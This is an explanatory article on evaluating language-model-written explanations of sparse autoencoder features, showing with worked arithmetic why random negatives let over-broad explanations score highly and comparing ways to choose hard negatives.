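# Hard negatives in scoring explanations of neural network features

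## How a feature explanation is written and scored

A feature explanation is a short, plain-language description of what makes one internal unit of a neural network activate, such as "names of months" or "verbs that introduce a quotation". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, need millions of these explanations, so they have one language model write them and another grade them. The grader uses the explanation to predict which passages of text activate the unit. A passage that leaves the unit inactive is called a negative. A hard negative also closely resembles the activating passages in its words, topic or structure. An explanation's grade can depend heavily on whether the test includes hard negatives.

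### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers called its activations. Interpreting this vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron is active for many unrelated things (Google DeepMind, 2024).

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it in two steps:

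$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector and $f(x)$ is a much longer vector. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$ low. Each entry of $f(x)$ is one feature. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Two features with similar decoder directions are probably related.

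The features an SAE finds depend partly on the training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and found that a feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time. Features are also rarely active. Those that appeared in nearly every run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and those that appeared in almost none were active on 0.18%.

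In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4. At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than 600 working years to label them all. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 16,000 to a million features in each SAE.

Machine-written explanations predate SAEs of this size. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 and score its own explanations. OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

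### From activations to a yes or no

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) described the pipeline now in general use in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as a software library called Delphi. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard for labelling features. They tried to beat it with a tool-using AI agent, which roughly matched it.

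To explain the features, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public text corpus, through the model and recorded where each feature activated and how strongly. This is a small sample for features that activate so rarely. In their main test case, an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never activated, and about 30% activated no more than 200 times.

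A language model called the explainer then writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and showed it 40 contexts per feature, each 32 tokens long. All 40 are positives, meaning contexts on which the feature activated, so the explainer never sees a context where the feature stayed off. They marked the activating tokens with delimiters, listed the activation strengths under each context, and prompted the model for a concise description of what the contexts have in common.

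A scorer, also a language model, then applies the explanation to 100 positives and 100 negatives. Ten positives come from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. The scorer receives five shuffled contexts at a time and labels each one 1 or 0.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring explanations costs far more than writing them. Explaining a million features costs about $200, while running the scorer on just 100 contexts for each of those features costs nearly $6,000 with Llama 70B. This is one reason test sets stay small.

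A bare yes or no throws away how strongly the feature activated. Paulo and colleagues think little is lost: since a feature is zero almost everywhere, a guess that knows only "on" or "off" could already capture most of the variance. And it makes the explanation a binary classifier, so the ordinary measures for classifiers apply. Suppose the scorer answers like this (the counts are invented):

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
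|---|---|---|
| 100 positives | 90 | 10 |
| 100 negatives | 30 | 70 |

- **Recall** is the share of positives that get a yes: 90/100 = 0.90.
- **Specificity** is the share of negatives that get a no: 70/100 = 0.70.
- **Precision** is the share of yes answers that are right: 90/(90 + 30) = 0.75.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of recall and specificity: (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive gets a higher confidence from the scorer than a random negative, with ties counting half.

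AUROC needs a scorer that gives degrees of confidence. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.80 here.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how many negatives the test contains. If the same scorer, with the same error rates, is given 900 negatives instead of 100, it produces 270 false positives and its precision drops from 0.75 to 0.25, while recall, specificity and balanced accuracy stay the same. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that some papers treat the explanation as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall. The definitions above take the feature's activation as the truth, as Paulo and colleagues do.

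Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, equals balanced accuracy when there are as many positives as negatives. Otherwise, it can make a scorer look better than it is. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, tests each feature on 14 sequences, ten random and four activating, and uses the accuracy of the scorer's predictions as the score. A scorer that answered no to everything would get 10 out of 14, or 0.71, provided none of the random sequences happened to activate the feature. The same scorer would get 0.50 on Paulo and colleagues' even split, so scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

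### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

The scorer can classify whole contexts or specific tokens. In detection, it predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in a context. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a context are the ones on which the feature activates.

Fuzzing therefore needs wrongly marked contexts as its negatives. In a July 2024 write-up of an early version of Delphi, EleutherAI, the research group behind it, described one way to make them by taking a context that activates the feature and marking other tokens at random. Scorers were bad at catching these, which worried the developers because randomly misplaced marks should be easy to catch.

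An explanation can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that activates on the "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". Its explanation describes verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive prose. In fuzzing, the scorer is shown the "is" with marks around it and classifies it as a match because it is a linking verb. The fuzzing score is 0.9. But linking verbs appear in many kinds of sentences, and the explanation doesn't help distinguish the ones that activate the feature, so the detection score is 0.43, which is below chance.

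Bills and colleagues introduced the older method, simulation scoring. A language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the unit activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Simulation scoring costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing. Researchers usually run it on a few strongly activating contexts plus some random ones, which biases the score towards recall.

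To compare three scoring methods with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 contexts in total. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. None of the three agrees closely enough with people to replace human judgement.

### Reading a score

On the Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features, the median detection score for real explanations was about 0.74, and the middle half of the features lay between 0.63 and 0.85. Random explanations got a median of 0.51. That is the floor, and it sits where it should for an even split of positives and negatives. So the usable scale runs from roughly 0.5 to 1, and a typical explanation lands about halfway up it. (Fuzzing gives nearly the same picture, 0.76 against 0.51.)

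Paulo and colleagues report other median detection scores that are useful for comparison. Explanations for an SAE with random weights scored 0.54. Those for a smaller SAE for the same Gemma model, with 16,000 features, scored 0.70, and those for a Llama 3.1 8B SAE with 262,000 features scored 0.83. Human-written explanations scored 0.74 on the Gemma features, the same as the machine-written ones, but only 100 features had a human-written explanation.

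The score also depends partly on the scorer, so a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the scorer could not use a correct one. When Llama 8B replaced Llama 70B as scorer, with the explanations unchanged, median detection fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Parkhamchuk and Payne give a starker example, a feature that activates on "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human expert's fuller explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. They suspect that the scorer handles the added qualifications poorly.

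Even with a perfect scorer, a single score does not show what is wrong with an explanation. A balanced accuracy of 0.74 could come from a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.53. The explanation is then too broad, because it covers nearly everything that activates the feature but also a good deal that does not. An example is "stop" for a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The same score could also come from a recall of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.93, in which case the explanation is too narrow and misses much of what activates the feature.

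Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example in which a neuron in an image model activates on pets and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, but only half of its yes answers are right, for a precision of 0.5, and its specificity is zero. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat, so its recall is 0.67. Recall alone therefore cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet", and precision alone cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet".

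Real pipelines produce both faults, and which one they produce depends partly on the positives that the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, it explained one feature as being about buffers, things that separate or protect. This fits the top examples well, but the feature also activates on "buff" and on "Buffy", the television character, and the explanation's detection score was 0.74. With examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer picked up those words as well, and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score. The strongest examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. The explanation based on the wider sample vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, hardly better than a random explanation.

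Positives, the contexts on which the feature activated, show whether an explanation is too narrow. They are simple to choose, since ten from each tenth of the activation distribution is a fair sample. Only negatives, the contexts on which the feature did not activate, can show that an explanation is too broad. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features activate on less than 0.1% of the dataset, so more than 99.9% of it could serve as negatives, but the test includes only a hundred. Paulo and colleagues chose theirs at random. The current version of Delphi lets the user decide how to choose them, through a setting that its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, lists as `non_activating_source`.

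## Why random negatives let broad explanations pass

Bills and colleagues found a unit that activates at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score. In their paper on scaling SAEs, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the simulation score's bias towards recall. The broad explanation correctly predicts activation on every "don't stop". It also wrongly predicts activation on "bus stop" and "stop sign", but a test made of strong activations and random text contains hardly any such phrases.

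Gao and colleagues also wanted to measure precision, but this was far too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. They first tried a kind of explanation that is cheaper to test, a pattern of tokens with wildcards, which they built with an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. The method starts from a text that activates the feature and looks for the shortest ending that keeps at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding, and any token that doesn't matter becomes a wildcard. For the "stop" feature, this should give something like "don't stop", since cutting "don't" would switch the feature off. A program can match such patterns against text with very little compute, which makes it practical to measure precision. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of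 0.05. But a token pattern can't express "food" or "formal prose", so most explanations still have to be in English, with a language model to apply them.

Detection ought to do better than simulation here, because half of its test consists of contexts where the feature is off. Paulo and colleagues concede in an appendix that random contexts don't do this job. Since most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, the remaining text is extremely varied, and a random piece of it is unlikely to contain the token in question. A test built from such pieces therefore can't show whether a feature activates on a token in general or only in a particular setting. (Elsewhere in the same paper they put the active share below 0.01%, which would make matters worse.)

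### The arithmetic of the "stop" example

Suppose that "stop" occurs in 0.5% of contexts and that a tenth of those contexts activate the feature. These figures are illustrative, as are all the "stop" figures below. Suppose also that the scorer applies the explanation "the word 'stop'" without mistakes. A million contexts then divide like this:

| Kind of context | Number | Feature | Scorer's answer |
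|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop", "can't stop" | 500 | active | yes |
| any other "stop" | 4,500 | off | yes |
| no "stop" | 995,000 | off | no |

Recall is 500/500, or 1. Precision is 500/5,000, or 0.10, so nine out of ten yes answers are wrong. But there are so many negatives that the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that get a yes) is only 4,500/999,500, or about 0.0045. Specificity is about 0.9955, and balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9955)/2, or about 0.998.

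With random negatives, a broad explanation can score 0.998 out of 1 even though it is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts activation. Plain accuracy over the corpus doesn't help either, because the broad explanation gets 0.9955, while one that predicts the feature never activates gets 0.9995.

No sampling has come into this yet: 0.998 is the score on the whole corpus. A real test adds a second problem, because it contains so few negatives. In a draw of 100 random negatives, the expected number with "stop" in them is 0.45, and the chance that there are none at all is

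$$(1 - 0.0045)^{100} \approx 0.64.$$

In about 64% of tests, the broad explanation scores 1.000, the same as the correct explanation, "'stop' after a negated verb". In another 29%, one random negative contains "stop" and the broad explanation scores 0.995, which is still too high for anyone to reject it.

Using more random negatives would make a test more likely to include a stray "stop", but the expected score would still be 0.998. A 95% chance of drawing at least one would require about 660 random negatives per feature. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for detection with Llama 70B, that would cost roughly $39,000 for a million features.

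How much the error matters depends on how the explanation is used. The label "stop" is true but incomplete for someone who looks it up after seeing the feature active on a text. But anyone who uses the feature to detect the word "stop" will miss 90% of its occurrences.

Random negatives do expose some broad explanations. With recall at 1, balanced accuracy is $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of random negatives that the explanation wrongly covers. For "stop", $q$ is 0.0045. The score drops to 0.95 for an explanation that covers a tenth of all text and to 0.75 for one that covers half. The Gemma feature explained as "linking verbs" has a detection score of 0.43, which shows that a vague enough explanation fails even against random text. Random negatives measure how common the wrongly covered text is in the corpus, so an explanation can be wrong about nearly everything it covers and lose almost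 no accuracy if that text is rare.

Random negatives make high scores hard to trust, but most real explanations already lose many points by missing positives or being vague about common words. The median detection score on the same Gemma SAE is 0.74.

### Larger dictionaries make it worse

Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific, and Paulo and colleagues repeat this prediction. The reason is easiest to see in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones.

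Suppose a small SAE has one feature for "stop", active on all 5,000 of the "stop" contexts in the million. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is correct. In a larger SAE, ten features might share those contexts, with 500 each, such as one for "don't stop" and one for "bus stop". If all ten are given the old explanation, it has a precision of 0.10 and a balanced accuracy of 0.998 for each. With a hundred features of 50 contexts each, precision drops to 0.01 and balanced accuracy to 0.9975. Balanced accuracy can't fall below about 0.9975, however finely the SAE splits the feature, because only 0.5% of contexts contain the word. A hundred different features could therefore have the same explanation and nearly perfect balanced accuracy. Something like this happens with real features. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations did not distinguish a feature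 from similar ones.

Paulo and colleagues' own activation counts fit the trend towards rarer features. In the Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, around 10% of features activated 200 times or fewer, compared with 30% in the larger SAE. The sample of 10 million tokens contained 312,500 contexts of 32 tokens, so a feature that activated 200 times was active in at most 0.064% of contexts, close to the 0.05% in the "stop" example. Part of this rarity comes from the corpus. When they counted on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share of such rare features in the larger SAE fell from 30% to 15%. They suspect that the larger SAE has learned more dataset-specific features.

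The larger Gemma SAE has a higher median detection score than the smaller one, 0.74 against 0.70, but this doesn't show that its explanations fit better. When feature splitting makes explanations less precise, scores on a test with random negatives hardly drop, so the larger SAE could score higher even if its explanations were less precise.

### Would a better measure help?

Replacing balanced accuracy with another measure helps only if the new measure penalises explanations that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this. Their Extra Labels Test starts from the correct explanation of a unit and adds random inputs to those it covers until it covers twice as many. Any sensible measure should then give the explanation a lower score. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 on over 90% of units. A companion test removes half of the covered inputs, to catch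 measures that favour explanations that are too narrow.

They ran both tests on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. In the simulation, the original explanation has precision and recall of 1, and the doubled one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The only thing left to vary is how often the unit is active. The drop in score after doubling was:

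| Measure | Active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.496 |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A top-and-random sample is half strong activations and half random inputs, the usual diet of simulation scoring.)

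At 10%, every measure in the table registers the change. At 0.1%, roughly the upper limit for most SAE features, balanced accuracy has practically stopped responding. The formula behind that row, for a unit active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and an explanation with $p$ times as many wrongly covered inputs as correct ones, is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{p\,\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the "stop" example, $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $p = 9$, so the formula again gives 0.998. Precision is $1/(1+p)$, or 0.10, and F1 is $2/(2+p)$, or 0.18. Neither depends on $\gamma$, so rarity doesn't affect them.

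The results on real units were similar. Doubling noticeably lowered F1 on 99.8% of units, but it lowered balanced accuracy on only 54%, AUROC on 59% and, as expected, recall on 0%. Precision passed this test but failed the companion test. The five measures that passed both were F1, correlation over all inputs, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and IoU (the number of inputs in both the explanation's set and the unit's, divided by the number in either).

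Real explanations are more likely to be too broad in the way that "animal" is too broad for "dog" than to be too broad at random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on image classifier neurons, replacing the random additions with true superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, which is right for F1 and IoU. Balanced accuracy did better than before, dropping noticeably on 65% of neurons compared with none with random additions, but it still fell well short of passing.

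Balanced accuracy is a reasonable measure in general. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and tested how reliably each measure ranked the correct explanation above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, balanced accuracy scored 0.80 and F1 scored 0.81. Most of the wrong explanations were unrelated to the unit, and balanced accuracy handles those well. Correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.88, but the same correlation on top-and-random samples scored only 0.66.

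That last pair of numbers shows a limitation of changing the measure, since both use the same correlation formula and differ only in the choice of inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain why Huang and colleagues (2023) had found that some of Bills and colleagues' explanations with very high simulation scores had fairly low F1.

F1 also depends on the sample. On 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the broad "stop" explanation has an expected 0.45 false positives, so its F1 is about 0.998. Its F1 is 0.18 only if the test has the same proportion of positives to negatives as the corpus. Collecting 100 positives at that proportion would require running the scorer on about 200,000 contexts. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, that would cost about $12 per feature, or $12 million for a million features, so testers oversample the positives.

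### Adding hard negatives to the test

The alternative is to choose the negatives differently. For the "stop" feature, a hard negative is a context with "stop" in it that doesn't activate the feature. The scorer answers yes to every one of these, so the false-positive rate on hard negatives is 1. If a share $h$ of the test's negatives are hard and the rest are random, the rate for the whole test is

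$$\text{FPR} = h \times \text{FPR(hard)} + (1-h) \times \text{FPR(random)}.$$

Putting in 1 and 0.0045 gives these scores for the same explanation:

| Share of hard negatives, $h$ | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

With only hard negatives, the explanation does no better than chance, because every context contains "stop" and the word therefore doesn't help predict whether the feature will activate. The correct explanation would score 1 in every row. With random negatives alone, the two explanations' scores differ by 0.002, which most tests can't detect, but making ten of every hundred negatives hard raises the difference to 0.05.

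The tester chooses $h$, and the scores in the table depend on that choice. The same explanation of the same feature can score 0.75 or 0.95, and a drop after adding hard negatives is partly due to how many there are. Scores from tests with different mixtures of negatives therefore can't be compared.

### Getting back to the corpus

None of the scores in that table is an estimate of how often the explanation is right in ordinary text. For that, the tester has to undo the oversampling and weight each group of contexts by its share of the corpus:

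$$\text{precision} = \frac{w_+ \times \text{recall}}{w_+ \times \text{recall} + w_{hard} \times \text{FPR(hard)} + w_{rest} \times \text{FPR(rest)}}$$

$w_+$, $w_{hard}$ and $w_{rest}$ are the corpus shares of the positives, the hard negatives and all remaining text. For "stop", these shares are 0.05%, 0.45% and 99.5%, and the error rates are 1 on the hard negatives and 0 on the rest. The formula gives 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.0045) = 0.10, which is the correct value.

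Fifty hard negatives and fifty others are enough for this estimate if the scorer makes no mistakes, but a hundred random negatives are not. If the random negatives include no "stop", as happens 64% of the time, the estimated precision is 1.00. If they include exactly one, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.01 and the estimated precision is about 0.05. No draw gives an estimate close to 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues make the general point that oversampling is harmless if the evaluator corrects for it afterwards, and they leave the design of good sampling schemes to future work.

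Without the weights, a hard-negative score does not determine an explanation's precision in the corpus. Suppose a second feature activates on 4,500 of the 5,000 "stop" contexts and stays off on the other 500, perhaps those about buses. "The word 'stop'" is a fairly good explanation of this feature, with a corpus precision of 0.90. But every hard negative still contains "stop", so the scorer answers yes to all of them and balanced accuracy remains 0.50. The explanation gets the same hard-negative score for both features, even though its corpus precision is 0.10 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

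Weighting has its own problems. It requires knowing each group's share of the corpus. Contexts that contain "stop" are easy to count, but a looser group of near-misses, such as texts on a similar topic, has no obvious boundary, and a text written for the test has no corpus share. Weighting also magnifies small mistakes by the scorer. If the scorer wrongly answers yes to 1% of the contexts without "stop", that adds 9,950 false positives per million contexts, more than twice the 4,500 that the broad explanation itself produces. Estimated precision falls to 0.03 for the broad explanation and from 1.00 to 0.05 for the correct one, so the estimate barely distinguishes the two. Fifty ordinary negatives wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, because a scorer with that error rate would get all fifty right about 60% of the time.

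So the unweighted score on hard negatives is better for deciding which of two explanations draws the boundary in the right place, while the weighted score, given a very reliable scorer, is better for estimating how often an explanation will be wrong in practice.

### What current evaluations use

Much of the older work used no negatives. In the human studies that Oikarinen and colleagues list, raters mostly looked at strongly activating images and judged whether the explanation fitted them, which measures only recall. The same list describes Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 SAE papers and the work of Bills and colleagues as using both top-activating and random samples.

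Random negatives remain common in papers from 2025 and 2026. Paulo and colleagues use them, as does *SAEBench*. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls *SAEBench* the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs and runs its explanation test at the default settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines how far scores depend on pipeline details, and it also draws its negatives at random. These are only a few papers, but they include the pipeline and the benchmark that many others build on.

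The tests are small, too. The last column applies the "stop" figures to each of them, assuming contexts of equal length:

| Evaluation | Positives per feature | Random negatives per feature | Chance that no negative contains "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, from all activation strengths | 100 | 64% |
| *SAEBench* | 4, from different activation strengths | 10 | 96% |
| van der Ben and colleagues | the 10 strongest | 10 | 96% |

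For his audit, Chanin ran the *SAEBench* explanation test five times on one Gemma SAE with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004, so the test is one of the more repeatable in the suite. But he could not check it against a known truth, as he did for several other tests, because his synthetic features have no natural-language meaning to explain. He notes that a metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Random negatives would have this effect, because a broad explanation that passes 96% of the time scores very consistently.

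Reporting habits don't reveal the problem either. Van der Ben and colleagues end with a checklist of what every paper should state about its scores: the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of random draws, the explainer model and a measure of stability. The checklist doesn't include how the researchers chose the negatives.

Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work. Their appendix on the problem also suggests where better examples might come from. If an SAE has split one general feature into several narrow ones, the contexts that activate a feature's most closely related features are natural counterexamples to an overly broad explanation. Similar decoder directions could help identify those related features.

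## Ways of finding near-miss contexts

"Hard negative" is a standard term in research on document retrieval, where a model learns to match a query with the texts that answer it. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a library of text encoders, uses the term for texts that look similar to the query but don't match it. *The Hard Negative Problem*, an online essay, gives the example of Dense Passage Retrieval, a system whose developers trained it on documents that ranked high in a keyword search but didn't contain the answer. Some documents found this way do answer the query, but nobody has labelled them as matches. ZeroEntropy's *In-Batch Negatives* describes how, if negatives taken from the same training batch include such unlabelled matches, the model learns to push apart texts that belong together.

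Testers of feature explanations can mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on human labels. They can run the model and its SAE on a text and discard the text if the feature activates. Some cases are still borderline, because many SAEs keep only the $k$ largest feature activations at each token, so a feature can be off merely because $k$ others were slightly larger. A text where this happens may resemble the positives in every way an explanation could mention.

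A hypothetical feature might activate on "sold" after a form of "be", as in "The farmhouse was sold to a young couple in May". If all its recorded positives come from property news, two wrong explanations fit every one of them. "The word 'sold'" ignores the grammar, and "news about house sales" covers only the topic. Each way of choosing hard negatives is better at catching one of these mistakes than the other.

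### Embedding retrieval

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Delphi uses one to find hard negatives when the user sets `non_activating_source` to "FAISS", the name of an open-source library for finding the vectors nearest to a given vector. EleutherAI's documentation describes the procedure:

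1. The encoder embeds the positives and a pool of non-activating contexts. The documented configuration uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder.
2. FAISS builds a searchable index.
3. Delphi searches the index for the non-activating contexts most similar to the positives and uses them as negatives.
4. Delphi can save the embeddings to disk, which makes later runs faster.

Embedding a pool of 10 million tokens costs $1.30 at the $0.13 per million tokens that Paulo and colleagues assume. Nearly every feature is off on more than 99.9% of contexts, so the pools for different features are almost identical, and the same embeddings can in principle be used for all of them.

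The documentation doesn't specify how a set of positives becomes a search query, and the choice affects which negatives come back. Write $E(p)$ for the embedding of a positive $p$ and $E(c)$ for that of a candidate $c$. Two natural ways to rank the candidates are

$$s_{\text{max}}(c) = \max_{p}\,\cos\big(E(p), E(c)\big), \qquad s_{\text{mean}}(c) = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} E(p),\; E(c)\Big).$$

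A program can search for contexts similar to each positive separately, or search once for contexts similar to their average. Averaging works badly for a feature like the one that activates on both "buffer" and "Buffy", because the average lies between chemistry and television and the contexts nearest to it may resemble neither. Separate searches avoid this, but similar positives will return the same contexts, so the program has to remove duplicates. It also has to remove the near-copies common in web boilerplate, which exact matching misses, because twenty slightly different copies of a licence notice test an explanation about as well as one.

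A bigger worry is which contexts the encoder treats as similar. The "was sold" feature is off on all four candidates below, so every "yes" from the scorer is an error. The similarities are estimates for an encoder that mostly captures topic, not measurements.

| Candidate | Similarity to the positives | "The word 'sold'" | "News about house sales" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "A young couple sold the farmhouse in May." | high | yes | yes |
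| B. "The farmhouse has been on the market since May." | high | no | yes |
| C. "The captain sold his teammates short." | low | yes | no |
| D. "Whisk the eggs until they turn pale." | low | no | no |

Retrieval returns A and B. Both are false positives for "news about house sales", but only A is a false positive for "the word 'sold'", and property news probably contains many more sentences like B than like A. If five of the fifty nearest contexts contain "sold", the explanation "the word 'sold'" has a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a balanced accuracy of 0.95, while "news about house sales" has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A tester who sees 0.95 on a test whose negatives are all "hard" could easily conclude that "the word 'sold'" is almost right. Sentences like C would show that it isn't, but the search doesn't return them.

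The same goes for features that depend on position, such as one that activates on the first word after a line break, because moving a line break hardly changes what a passage is about. Features that respond only to absolute position are rare, though. EleutherAI's July 2024 write-up put them at less than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2. Grammar is probably a more common difficulty.

Some indirect evidence suggests that encoders miss it. Paulo and colleagues tested a scoring method that embeds the explanation and ranks contexts by their similarity to it. One Gemma feature activates on words like "plus", and its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. Its simulation score was 0.73, but its embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about installation costs containing "plus" isn't similar to a description of conjunctions. Another feature had the opposite result,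 scoring 0.74 with embedding and 0.04 with simulation. Its explanation covers words that connect clauses or indicate movement. The encoder detected the motion mentioned in most of the positives, while the simulator chose the wrong tokens.

Across 800 explanations, the embedding score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with detection, which concerns whole contexts, but only 0.41 with fuzzing and 0.28 with simulation, which concern individual tokens. A larger encoder may not help much. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their 400-million-parameter encoder with a 7-billion-parameter one, the scores didn't improve significantly, although they consider the approach under-investigated.

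All of this compares explanations with contexts, but Delphi's search compares contexts with each other. A shared "plus" or "sold" might matter more there. An easy, direct check would be to count, for each feature, how many of the retrieved negatives contain a token on which the feature activates elsewhere.

Switching to FAISS also changes the explanations being scored, because Delphi then automatically uses its `ContrastiveExplainer`, which receives negatives as well as positives. A difference between scores from before and after the switch may therefore come partly from the explanations.

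### Neighbouring features

Paulo and colleagues suggest another measure of similarity, the closeness of two features' decoder directions. For example, a large SAE might split "sold" into several features, with one activating on "was sold" and another on "sold" after a person's name. Both add something about selling to the reconstruction, so their decoder directions are probably close. Contexts that activate the second feature but not the first are then near-misses that differ in grammar, which a sentence encoder tends to rank low. This method could find Candidate C even though it has nothing to do with property.

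In 2024, EleutherAI tried a method it called "neighbor scoring", motivated by feature splitting. For each feature, it found the ten others whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's own, and used their top activating examples as the negatives in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from more than 80% to roughly chance, but rose again when the negatives came from more distant neighbours.

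EleutherAI concluded that the explanations weren't precise enough to separate a feature from similar ones, but added that the scorer wasn't the only cause. Similar features often activate on the same text, and the developers hadn't filtered out contexts that also activated the target feature. Some of the "negatives" were therefore positives, and a scorer lost points for correctly identifying them. Retrieval researchers face the same problem, but the developers could have avoided it here.

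How much of the drop could this explain? Let $c$ be the share of supposed negatives on which the target feature is in fact active, and assume that the scorer says yes to them as often as it does to other positives. Then

$$\text{BA}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-c)\,\big(\text{BA}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and $\text{BA}_{\text{true}}$ is the score after removing the mislabelled contexts. Suppose the measured score was 0.52. If half the negatives were mislabelled, the true score was 0.54, which is hardly better. For the true score to have been 0.80, about 93% of the negatives would have to have been positives. So moderate overlap can't rescue the explanations. Nearly total overlap could, and for the ten closest features in a large dictionary it isn't out of the question. EleutherAI left the checking to future work. The recovery at greater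 distances doesn't settle the matter either, since more distant neighbours both differ more in meaning and share fewer contexts with the target.

Filtering is simple once the activations are saved. For detection, the target feature must be inactive on every token in the context, not just the one where the neighbour activates, because the scorer classifies the context as a whole.

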